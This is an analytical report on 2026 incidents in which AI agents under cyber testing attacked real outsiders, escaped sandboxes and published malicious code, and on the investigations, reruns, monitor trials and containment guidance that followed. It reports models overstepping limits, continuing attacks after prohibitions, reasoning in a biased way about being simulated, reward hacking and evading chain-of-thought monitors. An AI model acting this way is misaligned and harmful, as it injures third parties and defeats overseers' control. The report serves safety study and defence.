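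A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, imposed by law if necessary. OpenAI gave METR more data when asked, which counts in its favour, but the choice was OpenAI's, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

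METR wants investigators to have more access than it got, including the ability to search a model's training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they would also run ablation tests, in which a developer trains a model without certain data to find out what that data contributed.

Anthropic has promised METR broader terms for the review of its own four incidents, agreeing to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let its employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review. METR had published neither review by the end of October.

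It did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October, but this review assesses a company document, not the incidents. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic, which could have vetoed publication, made no redactions.

### Searching past transcripts

Investigators who know of one incident first have to check for others. Anthropic used AI agents for its July search of about 141,000 transcripts, mainly because they were fast. The search missed a fourth incident because the relevant transcripts were not in the set, so more careful reading would not have found it.

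Anthropic began its wider search of about 481 million transcripts with a filter that took little compute and looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This left roughly 2% of the transcripts for a Claude model to review. Such a filter works well when the behavior being searched for leaves a visible trace, but it would be much less useful for finding agents that had reasoned badly without doing anything unusual on the network.

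AISI ran a smaller search. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that by August AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour.

### Rerunning an incident with different evidence

A transcript records what the agent did, but not what would have stopped it. To find that out, investigators cut the transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has seen, and run the model from that point many times. Another model simulates the tools' responses, so nothing reaches the real internet.

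Anthropic did this with the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI. Just before the model committed to publishing it, the researchers inserted evidence that the model was on the real internet. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

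Reminders of the task's scope quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Rules that an operator states once, at the start of a task lasting thousands of turns, will probably have little effect by the end.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company it attacked was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, so more evidence that the company was real changed nothing. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. A firm note from the operator stopped all action against the company.

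The reruns also cast doubt on the most encouraging part of Anthropic's July account, in which an internal research model recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. When they told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its target, so a working way to quit might have prevented that incident.

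Rerunning an incident from partway through biases the results because the model starts with everything the original agent had already done, so some of its misconduct may only continue what that agent began. The invented tool responses may also be less convincing than the real ones.

### Questioning the model and reading its activations

Investigators can also pause a transcript and insert a question, as if a person had interrupted the test. When questioned soon after it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this.

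The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Anthropic found that 13% of Mythos 5's answers normally included an admission of possible harm, compared with 27% when it was told that the answer was a private note. 75% of Opus 4.7's answers included a claim that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When it was asked who exactly had given that authorisation, every answer included an admission that it had none. It is hard to tell which answer reflects what drove the agent, and the second question was leading.

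The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, a neater test because it did not involve asking the model about itself. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to be the product of real systems, while the agent had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something about the long task kept it from doing so.

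Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. It used an interpretability tool that writes a short description of what the activations appear to represent. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. This could be a sign of doubt that didn't appear in the model's text. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support at most.

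Anthropic puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is awkward in an investigation of biased reasoning, since the model under suspicion produced both. The reruns and the test with fresh copies seem more persuasive.

### AISI's experiments on the GitHub attack

AISI investigated how much it would take to make Mythos 5 leave the GitHub maintainer alone. It worked closely with Anthropic, and a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

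The researchers took the agent's history up to just before it proposed its malicious code and condensed it into the kind of summary that harnesses use in long tasks. They then replaced words such as "personas" in the summary with neutral ones and added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Individual edits stated, for example, that the account was older than the exercise, that the task never mentioned the account, or that the attack would affect real people. Finally, the researchers either let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

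After reading about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking regardless of how many edits it had read, including in all 25 reruns with 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they told the agent that the maintainers were real and that it should reverse anything it had done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

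This result is alarming and shows that a prohibition in the agent's own notes cannot be relied on, but it has limitations. The summary contradicted itself, because it still listed the attack among the agent's next steps. AISI also acknowledges that a real operator would normally put such a prohibition in the prompt. The figure of 3 in 25 is rough, and is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

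Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the reasons the models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and classed 15 kinds as plainly invalid, all of which favoured continuing. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which is circular.

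As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether new evidence justified this, the researchers had a separate model review the 25 reruns. It judged that the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 reruns, and towards a link in only one.

### Simulated replications

An experiment on one transcript can't show how common the behaviour is. AISI therefore wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a record of failed attempts, and ran eight models on them. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. In September, Anthropic had built its own simulated challenge, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and had run each model on it 150 times.

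| Model | Runs in AISI's scenarios | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took at least one severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | – |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | – |

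AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the models they compared, but their rates differed widely. Opus 5, for example, misbehaved in 1% of AISI's runs and 31% of Anthropic's. This is partly because Anthropic also counted faking identities, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. In Anthropic's tests, the model that simulates the environment also actively tries to bring out bad behaviour. None of these figures measures how likely a model is to do such things at work.

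GPT-5.5's 0% rate may reflect limited ability more than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, the main reason in their chain of thought was a practical obstacle. For the other models, the reason was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

Anthropic tried two more scenarios. In the first, it gave agents ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish inside their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst in its text. In the second scenario, a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, no released Claude model attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs, which suggests that learning to cheat in training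 can lead to much worse behaviour.

### How often agents overstepped in AISI's test

In the real incident at AISI, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, a count that does not depend on any simulation. The exact binomial intervals below give the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that count, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
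|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The clean record in the last line proves little. If a model oversteps with probability p in each run, the chance of 44 clean runs is (1 − p)^44. This chance is still 2.5% when p is about 8%, so any rate below that remains plausible. The five models averaged just under nine runs each. For a single model with nine clean runs, the upper limit would be about 34%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

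The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be due to chance, even though their intervals overlap. If both had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this unlikely would occur in about one in 50 such comparisons.

The runs weren't independent, although all of this assumes they were. Later agents used accounts, files and messages that earlier ones had left behind. An agent that starts with a working account and an invitation to join in is more likely to overstep than one that has to think of the idea itself. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore include some in which the agent would not have overstepped without what earlier agents had left.

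Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a group of connected runs and r measures how similar the results are within a group. AISI has not published a value for r. If, for illustration, the runs fell into groups of five and r was 0.3, the divisor would be 2.2, and the 43 runs would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Four cases in 20 would give an interval of roughly 6% to 44%.

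The leftovers from earlier runs may have raised the rate itself, so a wider interval solves only part of the problem. To measure how often Mythos 5 oversteps unaided, AISI would have to clear away everything left behind between runs. It would also need to use other challenges, since all 122 runs used the same one and a faulty prompt affected some of those runs.

Other counts may also include cases that were not independent. Anthropic counted four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked one company, and in the run it studied most closely, the agent found user accounts that other AI agents had probably left behind. The 700 attackers METR reported were taking part in one shared project, so they are closer to one large case than to 700 separate ones.

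### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, relying on its models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after the reruns and the test with fresh copies had convinced it that biased reasoning and recklessness contributed. Anthropic now says that it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

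AISI's view developed similarly. In August it said that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the incident, as The Record reported. It also noted signs of new and possibly deceptive behaviour. It was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it had concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning the model reached conclusions that let it carry on instead of following the evidence.

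The operational explanation is correct but incomplete. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, but even if isolation would have prevented them, the agents' behavior could also be at fault. The two explanations call for different fixes.

There is a reasonable case that the models honestly but wrongly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they were in one without internet access, and hacking exercises often imitate real services. Anthropic accepts that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when in doubt, because many training environments are simulated too. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original route when a message stated outright that the host was real.

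However, ordinary errors should sometimes go the other way, and none of the invalid reasons AISI collected did. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. A sincere belief in a simulation can't explain the behavior of Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real, or of the early version of Opus 4.6, which never described its surroundings as simulated.

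The word "motivated" may still suggest too much, since Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The effect of the scope reminders fits a simpler explanation, in which a model keeps doing what it has been doing and interprets new information to match. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reasoning that allowed them to finish tasks, but it had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of the training episodes it checked for Mythos 5. The rate did not rise as training went on, which counts somewhat against AISI's theory. Anthropic has not identified a single cause.

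Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that nothing is real. They cite an OpenAI figure that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of traffic from real internal work. A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when it could not.

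### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside AISI's own study. Anthropic's paper examines the GitHub attack in detail and also covers the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on why its successors behave better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models recognise when they are being evaluated.

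AISI has good reason to hesitate, because the newer Claude models' low attack rates may not carry over to ordinary work. These models generally did not attack once they had raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, and they raised it much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the runs that AISI checked.

Suspecting a simulation is different and can have the opposite effect. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. In Anthropic's scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

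The best evidence that better training helps comes from an experiment that only a developer could run. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished its training with more tasks that rewarded it only if it accepted failure. The copy's biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's final training because it suspected that they made the model lazy and its employees found the version without them more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake.

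The comparison is more informative than one between generations because both copies started from the same model. But the results come from simulated scenarios, and a model that has practised on many impossible tasks may simply have become better at spotting them. Training has probably helped, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 of AISI's runs, but AISI cannot tell whether it would have behaved the same way in a test it believed was ordinary work.

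## What developers and AISI changed in their own testing, August to October 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. It promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments. On 1 October 2026, about two months after the incident, AISI reported that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. Several of its teams had worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI called this the first phase, and "most" implies that some evaluations were still on hold.

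### How AISI's three changes address its incident

In July, AISI's agents could reach the whole internet. The usual alternative is an allowlist, which limits agents to a list of permitted websites. This would not necessarily have stopped the worst run, because the list might have included GitHub, where programmers get many of their tools. To prevent that attack, a control would have to block Tor and let an agent download files from GitHub without letting it open an account, write to a maintainer or propose a change.

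Real-time monitoring addresses the three-day delay before AISI noticed anything. A live monitor checks each action as the agent takes it, and can alert a person or hold the action until someone has reviewed it. Holding actions slows the test, so it makes most sense for those that nobody can undo, such as sending a message to a stranger.

Test designers can give an agent fewer reasons to go outside a task's scope by checking that the task can be solved within it, stating the scope in the prompt and starting every run from a clean state. AISI's July test fell short on all three. These measures take little effort, but none of them blocks an agent from leaving the scope. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack after reading a clear prohibition.

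AISI also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during an evaluation. This may matter as much as the technical work, because AISI had admitted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It already had technical tools. According to its list of publications, in March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers, and in July it published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. Neither would have flagged a connection that AISI had opened on purpose.

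### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that it was reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion with outside advisers, and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. Its technical report of 26 August sets out a plan to secure its research infrastructure, monitor its models' chain of thought, improve their alignment, and centralise its response to incidents. OpenAI described all of this as work in progress.

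OpenAI's infrastructure work covers network and access protections across all its research, tighter confinement of the code that agents run, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring and alerts. Each measure corresponds to something that went wrong. For example, many runs had shared a login to the package server, so their agents all had the same access. Automated security tests might have found the flaws in that server before the agents did.

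OpenAI also concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. Suppose a network barrier fails against one attempt in ten and a monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. If whatever breaks the barrier also disables the monitor, one in ten gets past both, the same as with no monitor. OpenAI's situation in July was closer to the second case, because the agents that attacked its network also read the credentials for its monitoring tool.

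Centralising incident response is probably one of the most useful parts of the plan. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue despite clear warning signs. More alerts would not have helped if the people receiving them had made the same decision.

The report also states that the guardrails in OpenAI's commercial products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had not applied those guardrails to a more dangerous model. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of the explanation, along with difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way to stop.

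Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, approved of some of the practical measures but thought OpenAI was wrong to see the problem as mostly mundane. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Its plan therefore covers training as well as the auditing of finished models. Mowshowitz makes a stronger complaint that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and gives none of its employees' reasoning. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders can't judge whether the decision to continue in June came from a bad procedure or bad judgment, and the remedy depends on which it was.

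### Stricter limits for GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which its rules require the strongest safeguards. In one test, the model built an attack that started when a browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI now says it needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment, and that they must address unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users.

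These abilities matter for containment because many sandboxes rely on the operating system to keep the agent in. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI's restrictions on the model include stricter isolation, encryption of its checkpoints (saved copies of the model), monitoring of sessions in which it uses tools, and extra controls to detect unauthorised behaviour.

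Chain-of-thought monitoring, a central part of the August plan, already looked less dependable by then. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI also says that the finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Still, a monitor that works only when the model isn't trying to evade it is of limited use for containment. Monitoring the model's tool use does not have this weakness, so adding it was sensible.

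### Anthropic's new tests and conditions for partners

Anthropic described its changes in a post on 31 August and again in its September assessment. It introduced more thorough monitoring and hardened the environments where it trains and tests models. Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. This last change most directly addresses the cause of Anthropic's four incidents, the misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Written requirements will help if they make one named party responsible for checking the internet connection before every test.

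Anthropic concedes that some of these measures go further than the incidents required, but argues that containment should not depend on any single layer. That seems right, given that OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated network.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown that a model might behave this badly. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has now added the three simulated scenarios from its investigation to its standard pre-release tests: the unsolvable hacking challenge, the sandbox tasks and the copy of the Hugging Face attack. These cover the failures Anthropic already knows about, and it expects other gaps to remain.

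Anthropic is removing or repairing training tasks that reward misbehaviour and adding more that reward good conduct. It warns that preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by a route nobody intended, gets harder as models advance. It has also promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with fixed criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria are useful because its first report of the July incidents left out the deletion of a user's account.

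### Would the new monitors have caught the incidents?

Anthropic produced the most direct evidence that any of these changes work by running several monitors and filters on the three incidents it had analysed in depth.

| Safeguard | What it does | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Block an agent's actions during a run | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 | Block dangerous cyber activity in a released model | Would have blocked all three |
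| Auto-mode classifiers | Block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors | Check the chain of thought afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness | Caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The monitor missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, shown in the last row. It accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic is trying to make its offline monitors harder to mislead.

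The success of the cyber classifiers has limited relevance to capability tests, because testers switch them off for those tests. A filter that would have stopped the attack on a stranger's database might well have stopped the attack on the practice target too. A monitor for capability tests has to distinguish between targets rather than techniques, so it needs a list of what the agent may attack, which the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did not contain.

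Three incidents are also too few to estimate a monitor's detection rate precisely. If a monitor catches all three, and the cases are independent, its true detection rate could be as low as about 30% (the lower end of an exact 95% interval). Anthropic developed the new monitors after the incidents, when it knew what they had to find, so these transcripts are an easier test than a new kind of incident would be.

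False alarms also matter, particularly for a monitor that blocks actions as they happen. The transcript of the Mythos 5 incident contains about 1,880 actions. A live monitor that wrongly blocked one in every hundred harmless actions would interrupt a run of that length about 19 times, and evaluators would soon be tempted to make it less sensitive.

Anthropic carried out all of these checks itself, and METR's outside review was still to come. AISI's Control Red Team, which attacks safeguards to find their weaknesses, was already testing frontier companies' internal monitors and had published early lessons on 23 July. It could usefully test the new monitors too.

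### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the model would still attack outsiders, and it published the results on 28 September. If newer models had stopped attacking outsiders, the quality of the barriers would matter less. With its most dangerous tests on hold, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including the websites, servers and people, so the attacks could not harm anyone. AISI told the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, and switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt if nothing intervened.

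In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It ran such supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust and install, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI's October study of the GitHub attack found a similar rate. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

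OpenAI, however, says that in its own evaluations GPT-6 Astra generally kept to security and safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true, because a model may respect limits better across a wide range of tasks and still be worse in a hacking exercise, where it has been told to attack something and has become more skilled at doing so. AISI's figure is the relevant one for anyone designing containment for cyber tests. Six days after publishing its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI qualified its claim by adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

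GPT-6 Astra usually noticed the simulation in the October study, and perhaps attacked because it correctly saw that no real people were involved. If so, 29.2% overestimates how often it would attack on the real internet. This is limited reassurance, because a model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are fake will also attack real systems when it misjudges them. Mythos 5 was uploading malware to a real package registry when it wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

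Anthropic has a test for Claude models that relies less on an invented environment. It reran real transcripts from just before a harmful decision and had other models choose the next step. The figures below show how often a model declined to go ahead, and some are approximate readings from a chart.

| Incident transcript | Model that was in the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
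| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently better than the models in the incidents. Opus 5 was perfect on one transcript but no better than the original model on another, where the much older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Newer models are therefore not reliably safer. Each replay covered only one step, so a model that declined may still go ahead on the next turn.

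Anthropic ran longer replays from the point where the research model had recognised a real company and backed off. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of these replays, the best result of any model. When asked, both newer models readily identified the reasoning in the transcripts as biased. But AISI's experiments had already shown that a model can give the right answer about an attack and then continue it.

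Evaluators who run thousands of tests need containment even if models rarely attack outsiders. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders in 0.3% of AISI's simulated challenges. At that rate, 1,000 similar runs would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one attack (1 − 0.997^1000), and Anthropic's first review in July covered 141,006 runs. The rate in real tests is probably lower, because most are less provoking than AISI's scenarios, but it would have to be far lower before testers could do without containment. Models have meanwhile become much better at getting past containment. For these reasons, containment has become more necessary since July, at least for cyber tests.

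### What tighter containment costs

AISI used an open connection in July to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Without one, a model may fail only because it lacks a tool that any criminal could easily get. The test then makes the model look safer than it is, and someone may release it on that basis.

Limits can make tests underestimate a model's abilities, but not overestimate them. Tight limits therefore cause little error with the strongest models, which succeed anyway, and the most error with models on the edge of a new capability, where the decision about safeguards is hardest.

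Evaluators have responded by making their test targets more realistic instead of connecting agents to real ones. On 1 December AISI published results from a new cyber range called Zero Energy. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company, and Claude Mythos Preview had completed it by April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes it as a business network whose design had gone through a security review. AISI did not deliberately plant a way in, so an agent has to find an unintended weakness, as it would in a real company.

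AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so it had evidently returned to this kind of testing. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved the range in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range was therefore solvable under the test conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more likely reflects a lack of skill. An evaluator can't make this argument when every model fails, but it could repeat a few runs with more tools, or with stored copies of useful websites, to see whether the result changes.

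Stored copies carry their own risk. OpenAI's package server was one such substitute for the internet, and the agents escaped through it. Any system that supplies a sealed environment from outside is part of its boundary, and testers have to secure it like the rest of that boundary.

Testers also cannot rely on short runs to make a test safe. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability it measures, and its work with Irregular showed that cyber evaluators need large computing budgets to measure what recent models can do. Longer runs measure an agent's ability more accurately, but they also give it more time to run out of legitimate approaches and try illegitimate ones.

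Full simulation of the kind AISI used for GPT-6 Astra carries no risk to outsiders and shows what an agent is inclined to try, but it measures ability poorly because another model decides whether each attack succeeds. Anthropic's new pre-release tests use an internal version of the same tool, so its results and AISI's may share some errors. AISI now in effect has one set-up for testing what agents can do and another for testing what they tend to do. Neither reproduces the situation that caused the trouble in July, in which an agent had a live connection with real people at the other end, and it is hard to see how any acceptable test could.

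### AISI's proposal for shared practice

Each organisation had so far fixed its own tests, mostly after its own accident. Other organisations may need the same fixes. AISI's September post also refers to a Reuters story of 5 August, based on reporting by The Information, about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing.

On 12 October, AISI proposed making such lessons common practice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent for frontier companies. It follows a speech on 22 September in which the British prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that models have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing their risks, and that these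 risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. For example, a check that applied only before release would have missed OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

AISI plans to develop the practices with companies and other technical bodies, including the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because it does not want to impose requirements. It expects that the results could later inform formal technical standards. This is probably the only approach open to AISI, which depends on companies for access to their models. The companies know their own infrastructure best, but they also have an interest in standards that they already meet. AISI has had to rebuild one of its own test environments, so it is better placed than most to notice if the standards only require what companies already do.

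## The Australian and Canadian containment guidance of late 2026

AISI aimed its October proposal at the companies that build frontier models, but many other organisations also test or use agents. That same month, a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for stricter containment and wanted models that can hack to be offline by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). The group included dozens of Canadian academics, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come* (2026). Australia published containment guidance on 12 November, and Canada's had appeared by early December.

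### Australia's guidance on test environments

ASD's first response to the summer's incidents covered the use of agents, although the incidents had happened in tests. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, ASD (2026) recommended isolating agents, monitoring them continuously, checking outside tools before deployment, and giving agents more autonomy only as assurance improves. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) described these recommendations as advice on deployment.

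In November, ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test models and agents to measure their cyber capability or to build them into cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, in which the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards. The cyber tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all fit this description.

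ASD addresses the guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise these tests and answer for their risks, such as chief information security officers. This is sensible because some of the summer's worst decisions were about risk, not technology. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert, and AISI kept allowing open internet access after its models had become too capable for it.

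The guidance does not cover production environments, for which ASD refers readers to the five-country guidance of May. The boundary may be hard to draw, since a security team that tries out an agent on its live alerts is testing it in production. The stated purpose also excludes tests unrelated to cyber security. OpenAI's first warning sign came from an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task, so organisations would benefit from applying the same advice more widely.

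ASD's first key action is threat modelling, which means working out before a test what could go wrong and how. For this, security teams start with an agent they have let in themselves, rather than the usual attacker trying to get in, and ask how it could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For example, if the agent can write to a server meant to supply software packages, it can store messages there, and if that server is online, the agent may be able to get out of the test environment through it.

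Testers should then limit the agent's permissions and give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. If a password valid for 30 days leaks at a random moment, whoever finds it can use it for 15 days on average. If it is valid for one hour, the average is 30 minutes. Agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, so what a credential gives access to matters at least as much as when it expires. Giving an agent short-lived credentials also doesn't stop it from using someone else's, such as the 14 that an OpenAI agent found in a public dataset.

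The guidance also covers governance, monitoring and human oversight. In its July advice, ASD had asked for overlapping controls on user inputs, tools, data sources, outputs and communication between agents. Communication deserves particular attention in a test because agents in separate runs may cooperate without anyone planning it.

Operators should test their emergency shutdown in advance and be able to both stop a test and isolate the systems involved. They need both because an agent may have started a program that keeps running after the model stops. ASD also wants incident response planned before the test. Afterwards, testers should fix the vulnerabilities they found and apply the lessons from incidents and evaluations to later tests.

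### Why ASD warns against relying on prompts and safeguards

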